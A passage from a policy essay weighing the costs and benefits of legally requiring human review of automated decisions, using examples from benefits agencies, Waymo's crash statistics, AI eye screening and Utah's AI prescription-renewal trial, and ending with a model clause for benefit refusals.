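The 87% also applies to only one step of the applicant's wait. If an officer used to spend 30 minutes on eligibility, the software would save about 26 of them. The department has introduced a similar system for study permit extensions, for which Immigration News Canada reported an average processing time of 162 days. Nearly all of that time is spent in a queue. Saving 26 minutes per file shortens the queue only if officers use the time to decide more files.

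### The official British estimate

The UK's 2025 reform let organisations automate most significant decisions. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2024), the government's impact assessment, estimates that the changes on AI and automated decisions would save businesses about £7.0 million a year, within a range of £0.7 million to £19.4 million. Almost all of the saving comes from legal advice that companies would no longer need to buy. The department assumed that about 835,000 businesses use personal data with AI, that 13% of them find the regulator's guidance unclear, and that clearer rules would cut those companies' legal bills by 5%. The saving is roughly £64 a year for each company affected.

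This is a small sum, and it measures the cost of confusing rules more than the cost of a required human. The assessment has no estimate of the salaries companies would save by removing reviewers, or of the harm to people whom unreviewed software wrongly turns down. It also has no figure for the benefit of better public services, for lack of numerical evidence. The government promised its bill would save up to 1.5 million hours of police time, but Police Professional's *New Bill will harness 'power of data' to cut bureaucracy* attributes those hours to ending a requirement that officers log why they looked at a record.

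ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the regulator's draft impact assessment, cites a forecast by the Department for Work and Pensions that algorithms for detecting benefit fraud could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. That money would come from finding fraud, which software can help with by flagging suspicious claims for an investigator to decide. Requiring an investigator would reduce the saving but need not eliminate it. The forecast also needs caution because Robodebt was expected to produce large savings too, and the Australian government had to pay the money back.

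Requiring a human may cost British companies little now because few have removed humans from their decisions. In a 2024 survey cited by the ICO, only 1% of businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making, though 10% of large ones did. The cost would grow as more companies could do without reviewers.

### What waiting does to a claimant

Delay also harms people, and the harm grows faster than the number of days. A Trelleborg manager quoted by UiPath asked how long people could wait for a decision "before people start to worry about putting food on the table". The part-time worker who claims housing benefit may be able to borrow from a sister for nine days, but after 60 days she may have taken an expensive loan or lost the flat.

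The wait for a review can also become much longer than the review itself. Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims a week and its caseworkers can review 950. The backlog grows by 50 claims a week and reaches 2,600 after a year. A new claim then waits nearly three weeks for a review that takes 20 minutes. A legislature that requires a human decision without paying for enough caseworkers will create such a backlog even if every caseworker is quick and careful.

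The software would have judged almost everyone waiting for a human review correctly. A compulsory review does mild harm compared with the severe harm that a wrongful refusal does to a few people, but it affects many more, and some of them will have no savings to live on while they wait.

If the agency has to keep paying an existing benefit until a human reviewer agrees to stop it, the delay helps the claimant. The agency bears the cost, because it will overpay some people who no longer qualify. Requiring a human is therefore easier to justify for ending a benefit than for starting one.

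In police work, the delay from human review may matter far more than the reviewer's time. Before the 2025 reform, British police who relied on an automated match, for example between a person and a watchlist of suspects, had to tell that person promptly or have an officer check the match first. Telling the suspect could ruin the investigation, and by the time an officer had finished checking, it might be too late to act. The reform lets police act first and have a person reconsider the decision as soon as practicable. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's central estimate is that this will require 810 reviews a year across the UK, each taking 15 minutes of staff time at £20.66 an hour, for a total of about £4,200 a year. The estimate excludes the harm to people whom police stop because of a wrong match.

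### A worked example

In this invented example, software decides 100,000 benefit claims in a year. It refuses 20,000, 2,000 of them wrongly, and approves 80,000, 1,000 of them wrongly. Caseworkers who review its decisions catch 30% of the errors, overturn 1% of the correct decisions, and spend 20 minutes on each case.

If reviewers check all 100,000 decisions, they correct 900 of the 3,000 errors but wrongly change 970 of the 97,000 right decisions, so the agency ends up with 70 more errors. The work takes about 33,300 hours, or roughly 20 full-time staff. If they check only the refusals, they correct 600 errors and wrongly change 180 right decisions, which leaves 420 fewer errors. This takes only about 6,700 hours.

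| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful approvals | All errors | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Review of every decision | 2,190 | 880 | 3,070 | 33,300 |
| Review of refusals only | 1,400 | 1,180 | 2,580 | 6,700 |

In this case, reviewing every decision to protect claimants wrongly denies benefits to more people than having no review, as the column of wrongful refusals shows. The caseworkers approve 600 people whom the software wrongly refused, but they also review 79,000 people whom it rightly approved and, at a false override rate of 1%, refuse 790 of them.

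The condition given earlier for review to reduce the number of errors can be rewritten as a break-even error rate. If *e* is the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate, review helps only if

*e* > *f* / (*c* + *f*).

If reviewers catch 30% of the software's errors and wrongly override 1% of its correct decisions, review reduces errors only when the software is wrong more than about 3.2% of the time (0.01 / 0.31). The software is wrong in 3% of all its decisions, so reviewing every decision slightly increases the number of errors. Reviewing only refusals would reduce errors, because the software is wrong in 10% of its refusals but only 1.25% of its approvals.

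Small changes in reviewers' performance can determine whether reviewing everything adds or removes errors. If the false override rate were 0.5% instead of 1%, the break-even point would fall to about 1.6%, and reviewing everything would remove 415 errors on balance. As the previous section explained, agencies rarely know either rate, so few could tell which result to expect. The two rates may also depend on which files are reviewed. Caseworkers who know that one refusal in ten is wrong have more reason to read carefully than those who find an error in one approval out of 80.

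The condition counts all errors equally, which is usually wrong. To correct this for the refusals, let *R* be the harm of a wrongful refusal, *A* the harm of a wrongful approval, and *k* the cost of reviewing one case, including the cost of the delay. Review is then worthwhile if

*c* × *e* × *R* > *f* × (1 − *e*) × *A* + *k*.

At the £20.66 an hour that the British government used for police reviews, a 20-minute review costs about £7. Suppose a wrongful approval costs the agency £500 and the delay does no harm. Reviewing the refusals would then be worth the cost if a wrongful refusal did more than about £380 of harm, which is less than many people's monthly rent. Reviewing only the refusals would cost about £138,000 a year, compared with £689,000 for reviewing every decision.

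Neither version of the condition accounts for anything an agency owes people regardless of accuracy. If a claimant is entitled to have a person consider her situation before the agency refuses her, the hours spent on correct refusals are not wasted, because they honour that entitlement. But this argument covers only people facing a refusal. Someone the software has approved would probably not want a second review that has a one in 100 chance of taking the money away.

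### Driverless cars

A driverless car makes thousands of decisions on each trip that could injure someone, and a person cannot approve them one by one. The strongest evidence that requiring a human could lead to more deaths comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. The company's calculations imply that average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury than human drivers would have had, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians.

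For its own cars, Waymo counts the crashes that it must report to the federal road safety regulator, whoever was at fault. For human drivers, it uses crashes that police recorded in the same areas, leaves out motorways, and adjusts the figures because its taxis spend more time in some parts of a city than others. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the roughly 32% that police never hear about. Without that correction, its cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, so underreporting by human drivers would make its cars look worse on that measure.

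The company admits that no perfect comparison exists. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, so the results are little evidence of how they would perform on a country lane in snow. The human average also includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in old cars with poor brakes. A sober professional in a new car would be a fairer comparison for a taxi, and would have fewer than 58 serious crashes, though probably more than three.

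In an earlier update, Waymo estimated that its cars were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days while driving just over 4 million miles a week. On that estimate, a rule that took the cars off the road for a year would have caused about 45 more of these crashes. This assumes that average drivers would have driven the same miles. If some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home, the number is lower.

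Some legislators have tried to put a human on the loop by requiring an operator inside driverless vehicles. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a trained operator in heavy driverless lorries, but Governor Newsom vetoed both. In 2025, Boston city councillors proposed requiring one in driverless cars.

Waymo's record suggests that requiring a human operator in each car would save few lives where its taxis already run. Even a perfect operator could have prevented only about three serious crashes in 271 million miles. If the cars averaged 15 miles an hour, that would have taken 18 million hours of watching, or 6 million hours for each crash. Real operators would get bored and might sometimes grab the wheel when the car was right. They would also cost as much as taxi drivers, so the company would run fewer cars and people would drive more of those miles themselves.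 The calculation would be different for a new company whose cars had no record, because nobody would know how many crashes an operator could prevent.

### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, but doctors can usually prevent blindness if they find the damage early. Many patients never have a yearly eye examination because it means a separate trip to a specialist. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first system to screen for this disease without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports within minutes whether the patient should see a specialist. In the trial behind the authorisation, it detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others.

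A specialist may well be more accurate than an AI, but can only examine patients who turn up. In a trial published in 2024, Wolf and colleagues offered young people with diabetes either an AI eye examination during their clinic visit or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group had the examination, but only 22% of the others completed theirs within six months.

Suppose 100 patients at a clinic have the disease, and 22% of patients visit an eye doctor, whether or not they are sick. A flawless eye doctor would find 22 cases, because the other 78 patients would not come. Software that examined everyone at the clinic would find 87. The other 13 would go home believing their eyes were healthy, without any person having looked at their photographs, which is a serious failure but a much smaller one than missing 78.

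If a rule required a doctor to read every photograph, staff could still take the pictures on the spot and send them to a specialist, so the clinic would not necessarily return to 22 cases. The delay would then depend on how many specialists were available. In a city with plenty, patients might get an answer the next day. Where there are few, the photographs would join a queue, and some patients would be hard to reach by the time the answer came. A specialist already examines everyone the system flags, so only the all-clear is given without a human.

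### Prescription renewals in Utah

On 6 January 2026, Utah agreed to let Doctronic's AI system renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. State and federal laws do not technically allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The system covers about 190 drugs, excluding controlled substances, and can only renew what a clinician has already prescribed.

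Doctronic argues for automation by pointing to people who run out of medicine. Matt Pavelle, one of its founders, told Fierce Healthcare in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that failure to take medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting the prescription. Multiplying the two gives 37,500 deaths, but automatic renewals could not prevent all of them, because Pavelle's examples of difficulty include being unable to afford the drug.

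Utah's trial of AI-driven prescription renewals was designed to withdraw the doctor in stages. In the first stage, doctors were to review the first 250 patients, a step that *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (*JAMA Health Forum*, March 2026) counts among the trial's "meaningful safeguards".

In this stage a doctor must authorise every prescription renewal before it goes to a pharmacy, so the human is in the loop. Healthesystems reports that, under the original agreement, doctors would review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it was issued, but Fierce Healthcare describes a check of only 10% of cases. After that, doctors would review random samples, which puts them over the loop.

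Seven months after the agreement, the trial was still in its first stage, so its results so far show how often doctors agreed with the software, not what happens without doctors. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. Either the first or the second doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

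Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals. The first doctor would hold up about 65 of them, and a second doctor would also decline to approve about 22 of those. The resulting 97% approval rate overstates the system's performance, because the second doctor checked only renewals that the first had questioned, so the second check could only raise the rate. The software also erred towards caution. Doctors judged 31% of its referrals on clinical grounds to be unnecessary.

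At the launch, Doctronic said its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). Treatment plans and renewals are different tasks, so the 91% does not refute that claim, but it does show that the claim was a poor guide to performance on renewals. Both of the trial's figures also fall short of the standard Utah set for Legion, a second company with a similar trial. Doctors must agree with its system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests before they stop reviewing cases in advance, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

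About three months into the Doctronic trial, the same office reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, though patients had mentioned getting help in several languages and at any hour, which a doctor's office may not offer.

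In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the trial's immediate suspension. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reported that the state refused and later set up a joint working group with the board. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that by October, Utah had extended the experiment to the companies Nolla and August AI as well as Legion, and that two large health systems had signed on.

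Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, thinks Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals deserves serious analysis but sees a drawback in skipping the doctor's visit. A doctor renewing a prescription in person can also notice other problems, as Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute explains in *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. A patient who renews her blood-pressure pills online in five minutes may miss the check that would have found her diabetes. She is worse off only if she would otherwise have gone to the doctor rather than stopped taking the pills.

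### What the averages leave out

Defenders of a required human can accept these figures and still object that averages hide rare disasters. Crashes in the United States kill a little over one person for every 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's whole distance. That is too few to establish how the cars compare with human drivers on deaths alone. The cars also share their software, so a faulty update could give thousands of them the same defect overnight.

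The Utah trial is far smaller. If doctors found no dangerous renewal among 250 patients, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 250, or 1.2%. Across 100,000 patients, that would be 1,200 dangerous renewals. Keeping a doctor in the loop limits how quickly such an error can spread, if the doctor would recognise it. A company might also limit the damage by switching the system off, but somebody would first have to notice the fault, and a patient who receives the wrong pills at home may not.

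This objection is strong for a new system and weakens as experience with it accumulates. A rare disaster also has to be very large to outweigh a steady reduction in harm. If driverless cars prevent 45 serious crashes a year, an update that caused ten would be a scandal, but people would still be safer overall.

Much of the favourable evidence also comes from parties that benefit from good results. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed its renewals, although the state has since begun an independent review. Trelleborg's figures come from the town and its supplier. Waymo's figures are better because the company publishes the identifying numbers of its crash reports, so outsiders can repeat the analysis. Quartz also reports that the research has passed peer review. Outsiders still depend on the company to report each crash, though federal law requires it to do so. The figures may be accurate, but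 because of who produced them, a legislature has a reason to keep requiring a human until someone independent has measured what happens without one.

The savings may not reach the public either. The municipality of Trelleborg promised that automation would leave more time for work with individual citizens. The Eticas Foundation, a group that audits algorithms, reports that the town cut its benefits caseworkers from 11 to three and did not inform applicants about the automation. Claimants gained if the other eight caseworkers moved to helping people find jobs, but if the town stopped employing them, taxpayers gained and claimants with complicated problems had fewer people to ask. In the Utah case, Mello notes that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for harm, so the company could keep the income from renewals and leave patients to deal with any harm from its mistakes.

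Applicants benefit from faster automated decisions even if the agency keeps the money it saves on salaries. A family that gets its social assistance in one day instead of ten can buy food nine days earlier.

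## How can a requirement be written so that the human really decides?

If a law requires only that a human decide, an agency can hire one caseworker, give her twenty seconds per file and call the result a human decision. Legislatures can prevent this in several ways, and can combine them.

| Design | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers by impact | People check trivial decisions while serious ones go unchecked | Assessing every system; errors in the low tiers stand |
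| Review of refusals only | Reviewers spend time on approvals and wrongly reverse some | Wrong approvals stand |
| Conditions on the reviewer | Rubber-stamping | More staff and slower decisions |
| Seeded tests and published override rates | Nobody knows whether reviewers catch errors | Staff time and realistic test cases |
| Proof before use | Agencies promise oversight that does not work | Experiments and delay |
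| Later review with deadlines | Claimants go unpaid while an appeal drags on | Payments to some people who do not qualify |
| Stop powers | Nobody can approve each action in time | Constant monitoring and false alarms |
| Earned exemptions | Review continues after it has stopped helping | Regular measurement and staff in reserve |

### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal departments must score an automated system before they use it, and the score determines whether a person has to decide. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department answers 65 questions about risks, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about how it manages them, worth up to 77. If it earns at least 80% of the points for managing risks, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. A final score of up to 25% of the maximum puts the system at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up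 to 75% at Level III, and anything higher at Level IV.

The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lets software decide alone at Levels I and II, where the effects are usually brief or reversible. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, and people must also be involved at specific points before it. The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its 2024 consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept the division between levels and proposed that departments record each human override and use the records to find faults.

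The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers systems that only assist an officer, even if the officer makes the final decision. A department therefore can't avoid the directive by adding a person. The GDPR's Article 22, by contrast, stops applying once a person takes a real part in the decision.

The scoring gives surprisingly little weight to the harm a decision can do. Questions about the decision and its impact carry 60 of the 169 points, while questions about data carry 55. A system with the worst possible answers on decision and impact but no other risks would score 36%, which is Level II, and could refuse people without a human involved. The housing software reads official records and applies a fixed limit, so it might stay at Level II, even though a claimant who is refused can lose her flat.

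The deduction can also remove the requirement for a human to decide. Suppose a system scores 90 points, or 53%, which puts it at Level III. If the department earns 62 of the 77 points for managing risks, the score falls to 76.5 points, or 45%, and the software may decide alone. Departments earn those points mostly for having processes such as consultations and audit trails. Letting the software decide alone might be reasonable if the department had shown that its precautions reduced wrongful refusals. Under the tool's instructions, departments that don't know the right answer to a question should choose the lowest-scoring one, so they can lower their score by not investigating a risk. Departments must publish their results, which at least lets outsiders challenge them.

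Any system of tiers is also limited because it sets the level of review for the software rather than for each claimant. Losing a month's housing benefit is an inconvenience for someone with savings and may mean eviction for someone without, but both get the same level of review.

### Reviewing only refusals

A legislature can require a person to make any adverse decision and let software approve everyone else. In the invented example of 100,000 claims, this rule removed 420 errors, while having a person review every decision added 70 errors. California, Arizona and Texas already apply such a rule when health insurers decide whether care is medically necessary.

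The definition of a refusal has to include leaving a claim unanswered as well as approving only part of it. If only a person may refuse a claim, an agency short of caseworkers can let the software leave doubtful claims pending for months. A deadline prevents this if missing it has a legal consequence, such as a provisional payment.

If caseworkers receive only refusals, they know what the software concluded about every file. An agency could mix in some claims that the software would have approved and hide the software's answers. Adding one of these claims for every four refusals would increase the work by 25%, and caseworkers would still know that most of the files were refusals.

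The rule suits benefits better than jobs, because an agency can approve every claimant who qualifies. An employer with 5,000 applicants for five posts must turn down 4,995, so a rule on refusals would leave almost nothing to automate. Employers also tend to give more human attention to the applicants they accept than to those they reject. The ICO describes a hiring process in which a manager weighs the successful candidate's score, profile and answers but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low score. It concludes that the same process can involve a person meaningfully for some applicants and not for others.

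### What the reviewer needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, published a paper on human oversight in September 2025. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues:

1. The system gives the reviewer a way to intervene and override it.
2. The reviewer has the information needed to understand and evaluate its decisions.
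3. The reviewer is free to overrule it when appropriate.
4. The reviewer has intentions that fit the role, such as wanting the outcome to be fair.

Article 14 of the AI Act also requires that people be able to override a high-risk system, but a legislature that wants to guarantee more than this ability needs to turn these conditions into specific duties.

A law could require the reviewer to consider evidence that the software did not use, such as payslips or the claimant's explanation. SB 947, California's law on dismissals, does not require this. The EDPS also suggests that a welfare system should alert a person when official income records conflict with what the claimant declared. Such an alert would have flagged the part-time worker's case if she had declared her usual 900, and it adds little work because most records don't conflict. But it works only for conflicts that the designers anticipated.

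An explanation of the software's reasoning is a poor substitute for new evidence. The paper cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Their choices were less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation.

The paper gives no figure for how long a decision should take, because some tasks take longer than others. A caseworker who spends 20 minutes on each file can decide about 20 refusals in a working day, so a law might set the limit at 20 a day. Under that limit, Cigna would have needed about 140 doctors to refuse the 121,000 claims that one doctor refused in two months. This would be expensive, and the limit still wouldn't ensure that the doctors spend the time reading.

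Formal authority to overrule the software may also have little effect if managers discourage its use. Polish clerks had the power to change the computer's classification of unemployed people, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. A law can forbid managers to set targets for how often officials agree with the software, or to punish officials for honest overrides that turn out to be wrong. It can also require written reasons for agreeing with the software as well as for overruling it, so that agreeing is no longer quicker. However, protecting officials who make honest mistakes also makes it harder to discipline those who favour their friends.

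A second reviewer is another safeguard. The EDPS distinguishes between having one official check another's decision and having both decide separately without seeing each other's answer. Deciding separately prevents the second official from copying the first. Suppose each official catches 30% of wrongful refusals and wrongly overturns 1% of correct ones, and either can overturn a refusal. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they would catch 51% and wrongly overturn about 2%. But the staff cost doubles, and their mistakes will be related if both see the same misleading tax record.

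Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London councils, lists controls that an Austrian court treated as evidence that decisions were not solely automated. They included training in independent assessment, routine scrutiny of results, record-keeping and discussing the outcome with the person concerned. The discussion is probably the most useful, because the person can give the reviewer information the software did not have. Staff can be trained and keep records without ever changing a decision.

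### Testing the reviewers

In X-ray screening, a technique called Threat Image Projection inserts fake pictures of dangerous items at unpredictable intervals. The screener learns at once whether she spotted the item, which keeps her alert and lets her employer measure her performance. For a similar reason, Mitchell and colleagues suggested planting errors in the work of people who supervise AI agents.

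A benefits agency would need to plant correct refusals as well as wrongful ones, since an official who reversed everything would otherwise get a perfect score. A test with 100 of each would take about 67 hours at 20 minutes a case, which is 1% of the time needed to review all the refusals in the invented example. It would cost about £1,400 at the hourly rate the British government used for police reviews. If the officials corrected 30 of the 100 wrongful refusals, their true catch rate would probably lie between about 21% and 40%. That is precise enough to judge the agency, but not individual officials, who would each see too few planted cases.

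Benefit claims are harder to fake for a test than X-ray images. A planted gun is visible in the image, but a tax record of 2,700 doesn't show that the sum covers three months' wages. A realistic test would need an auditor to play the claimant and answer the official's questions. Even then, it would measure only how well officials catch the kinds of error the auditors thought of.

Publishing override rates is cheaper but reveals less. An external audit cited by the EDPS found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, software that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without the software's error rate. A very low override rate, like the Polish clerks' one case in 100, is a good reason to investigate. But a legal minimum would encourage officials to change decisions at random, so a law should require agencies to publish the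 rate alongside test results without setting a target.

### Proof before use

Ben Green, the researcher who argued that ineffective oversight can legitimise bad systems, proposed in 2022 that regulators should presume human oversight is ineffective until an agency shows otherwise. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to write a report justifying it and showing, with experiments, that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report.

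Existing rules rarely require this kind of evidence. According to a paper listed by ECGI, a corporate governance research institute, most oversight rules focus on an algorithm's predictions in isolation, even where a person must make the decision. To meet Green's standard, a housing agency could take 400 old claims whose right answers it knows and compare how accurately they are decided by the software alone, by caseworkers alone, and by caseworkers who see the software's answers. Green proposes starting with cheap experiments on members of the public, repeating the useful ones with the staff who will do the job, and continuing to monitor after launch.

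Green's proposal can leave a decision to the software if the software does best alone. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm would decide mostly or entirely by itself. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people would decide without it. Between those extremes, people would decide by default, and an agency could add the algorithm only if tests showed that it improved their decisions.

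The proposal puts the cost on the organisation that wants the software, which seems fair, but a small town may not be able to afford the experiments. The results also go out of date when the supplier changes the software, and a short experiment cannot reproduce the boredom a caseworker feels after years in the job. Governments have tried something like the public approval stage. Since 2018, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have had to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. Green found no policy that required testing how people and an algorithm work together before the algorithm is used.

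### Paying while the claimant waits

A legislature that lets software decide first can still limit the harm by setting a deadline for human review. For example, if a claimant disputes a decision and no official reviews it within ten working days, the agency would automatically restore her benefit or, if she is a new claimant, start paying her provisionally. The UK's Article 22C gives people a right to human intervention but no automatic remedy like this if the review is late. The Canadian consultation draft would require departments to ensure timely recourse, but it doesn't specify a number of days.

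Automatic payment when a review is late makes delay expensive for the agency, which decides how many reviewers to employ. Suppose 1,000 people dispute a refusal and the agency misses the deadline for 200 of them. If 100 of those 200 do not qualify and each receives £500 before an official decides, the agency loses £50,000. It can avoid most of that loss by hiring enough reviewers. The law should also say whether claimants must repay the money, because a poor family that has to repay it a year later could be worse off than if the agency had refused the claim promptly.

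This design doesn't help people who never dispute the decision. In Michigan, people appealed only about 7% of the fraud findings. The design works best where a notice is certain to arrive and the claimant will immediately notice the loss, such as when a monthly payment stops.

### Stop powers where seconds matter

When a decision must be made within seconds, a person may be able to stop the system (a human on the loop) but not approve each action (a human in the loop). *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) recommends a human on the loop for low-risk systems, such as software that processes reports of minor side effects in clinical trials, and a human in the loop for medium- or high-risk ones. Automatic emergency braking doesn't fit this scheme, because the risk is high but nobody has time to approve the braking. A law therefore has to consider the time available as well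 as the risk.

The power to stop a system is of little use if the operator does not understand what it is doing. The EDPS cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic stabiliser control sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. The pilots had received too little information and training, and struggled to override it in an emergency. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. The EDPS also warns against assuming that a system will hand over control in a situation it cannot handle, since it may not detect that anything is unusual. It recommends building in limits that halt or modify the system's actions.

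A person's power to stop an automated system is more useful for preventing later errors than for catching the current one. The operator of a fleet of driverless cars cannot prevent a braking error that takes half a second, but can withdraw the faulty update that caused it. The law should name who can stop the system and let them do so without first asking a manager whose bonus depends on keeping it running. It should also specify what happens after a stop. A car needs somewhere safe to pull over, and a benefits agency that halts its software should stop issuing refusals but continue making payments. The drawbacks are that someone has to watch the system at all hours and that each false alarm interrupts a working service.

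### Exemptions that an agency can lose

Another option is to require a person at first and drop the requirement when the software performs well enough. In Utah's trial with Legion, for example, doctors stop checking prescription renewals in advance once they have agreed with the software often enough.

This test is weak because it measures agreement, not accuracy. Doctors who approve everything without reading it would produce 100% agreement, so a company would earn its exemption fastest with the most careless reviewers. A better test would have independent experts decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's answers. To be reasonably confident that fewer than 1% of refusals are wrong, they would need to check about 300 refusals at random and find no errors, or check more if they find some.

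An average error rate can also hide a group for whom the software performs badly. Suppose 5% of claimants have irregular wages and the software gets 12% of their claims wrong, but only 0.4% of everyone else's. Its overall error rate is 0.98%, so it would pass a 1% standard. The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups, and more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is lower. It also warns that sampling finds errors only after the decisions have taken effect, and may miss errors in unchecked cases.

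The exemption should end if errors rise, but by then the agency may have no one left to review cases. A town that had cut its caseworkers as far as Trelleborg did could not resume human review immediately. A law could require agencies to keep enough trained staff to handle the refusals, which would use up part of the savings from automation. Without those staff, the threat to withdraw the exemption isn't credible, because withdrawing it would leave claimants waiting for months.

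### Banning the use, or relying on liability

Some critics think this drafting effort is misplaced because no reviewer can fix certain systems. The EDPS says recruiters should reject emotion recognition outright instead of relying on oversight to reduce its risks. The Federation of American Scientists' memo to US state officials, *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), says too many leaders work out how to introduce AI before asking whether to use it. Green argues that even perfect human oversight could not fix a system that expands surveillance or entrenches injustice, and would make such a system harder to oppose.

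This argument is right about systems whose purpose is the problem. A reviewer can correct a mistaken match from a face recognition system, but the police have still scanned everyone in the street. Some harm may also come before any review, as when officers stop and search someone the software picked out and then let him go. The argument is much weaker for housing benefit. Comparing a claimant's income with a limit is legitimate, and a caseworker who sees the payslips can correct the result. Banning the software would also bring back slow decisions for the large majority whose claims are simple.

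Other critics would drop the human-review requirement and make deployers pay for the harm they cause. If each wrongful refusal cost an agency £1,000 in compensation, the agency would have a reason to employ reviewers wherever they prevented enough errors, and to spend the money on better software elsewhere. Nobody would have to sign off on decisions as a formality. Auditors would measure error rates, and the legislature would not have to guess the right caseload or training for reviewers.

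Liability works only if someone discovers the error and can claim for it, and people often do neither. A public agency pays any compensation with taxpayers' money, so the manager who chose the software may not worry about it. The law also has gaps. Bauer, who wants suppliers to promise to pay if oversight fails, notes that the European Commission withdrew its planned AI Liability Directive in February 2025. A revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes defects easier to prove but does not cover purely financial losses such as an unpaid benefit.

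Audits could solve part of this problem. If an audit found that the software had misread back pay, the law could require the agency to find and pay everyone affected, including people who never complained. That would have helped more of Robodebt's victims than individual appeals did. Payment would still come too late for a family that had already lost its flat, and it would not satisfy people who think the agency owed them a hearing before it refused them. For decisions with those consequences, liability and audits work better alongside a human decision than in place of one.

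### A model clause for benefit refusals

The following clause combines several of the designs. The numbers are starting points that a legislature should adjust after the first round of tests.

1. An agency may refuse, reduce or end a benefit only after a named official has decided the case.
2. Before deciding, the official must tell the claimant which facts count against the claim, allow ten working days for an answer, and consider both the answer and the evidence behind those facts.
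3. The official must have the power to grant the claim, may decide no more than 20 such cases a day, and must give reasons for following the system as well as for overruling it. The agency may not reward or penalise officials for how often they agree with the system.
4. Twice a year, an independent auditor must test the officials with correct and incorrect refusals that look like real cases, and publish the results. If the officials correct fewer than half of the incorrect ones, the agency must stop using the system to prepare refusals until they pass a new test.
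5. If the agency has not decided a new claim within 30 working days, it must pay the amount claimed until it decides. It may recover this money only if the claimant was dishonest.
6. A refusal that breaches paragraphs 1 to 3 has no effect. In a dispute, the agency must prove that it complied.

Under this clause, an official would have to tell the part-time worker in writing that her record showed earnings of 2,700 last month. She could reply that this was three months' pay, and the official would have to address her explanation before refusing her claim. Software could still approve other claims in minutes.

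An agency might appear to comply while automating the official's work. It could assign each official 20 refusals a day, but also so many other duties that each file gets thirty seconds. An AI system reads the claimants' answers and drafts reasons that mention their payslips, and the official signs. The file would show a named official, a lawful caseload and reasons tailored to the case, so the agency might well win a dispute under paragraph 6. Paragraph 4 is the better safeguard, because officials who do not read the files will miss most of the planted errors unless the AI catches them. But the test might come six months after the practice began, so paragraph 4 also needs a sentence requiring any agency that fails a test to make a new decision in every case it has refused since it last passed.

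The agency could also avoid making refusals. Its website asks for the claimant's income, finds that 2,700 is over the limit, tells her that she does not appear to qualify and closes the form before she can submit it. No official has refused her, and the 30 days never start because the agency has not received a claim. The clause as drafted does not prevent this. It needs a seventh paragraph stating that an agency refuses a claim if it prevents someone from submitting it, rejects it as incomplete or treats it as withdrawn without the claimant's written request. The website would then have to let her submit the form despite its warning. Some people would still believe the warning and give up, and no official would see their claims.
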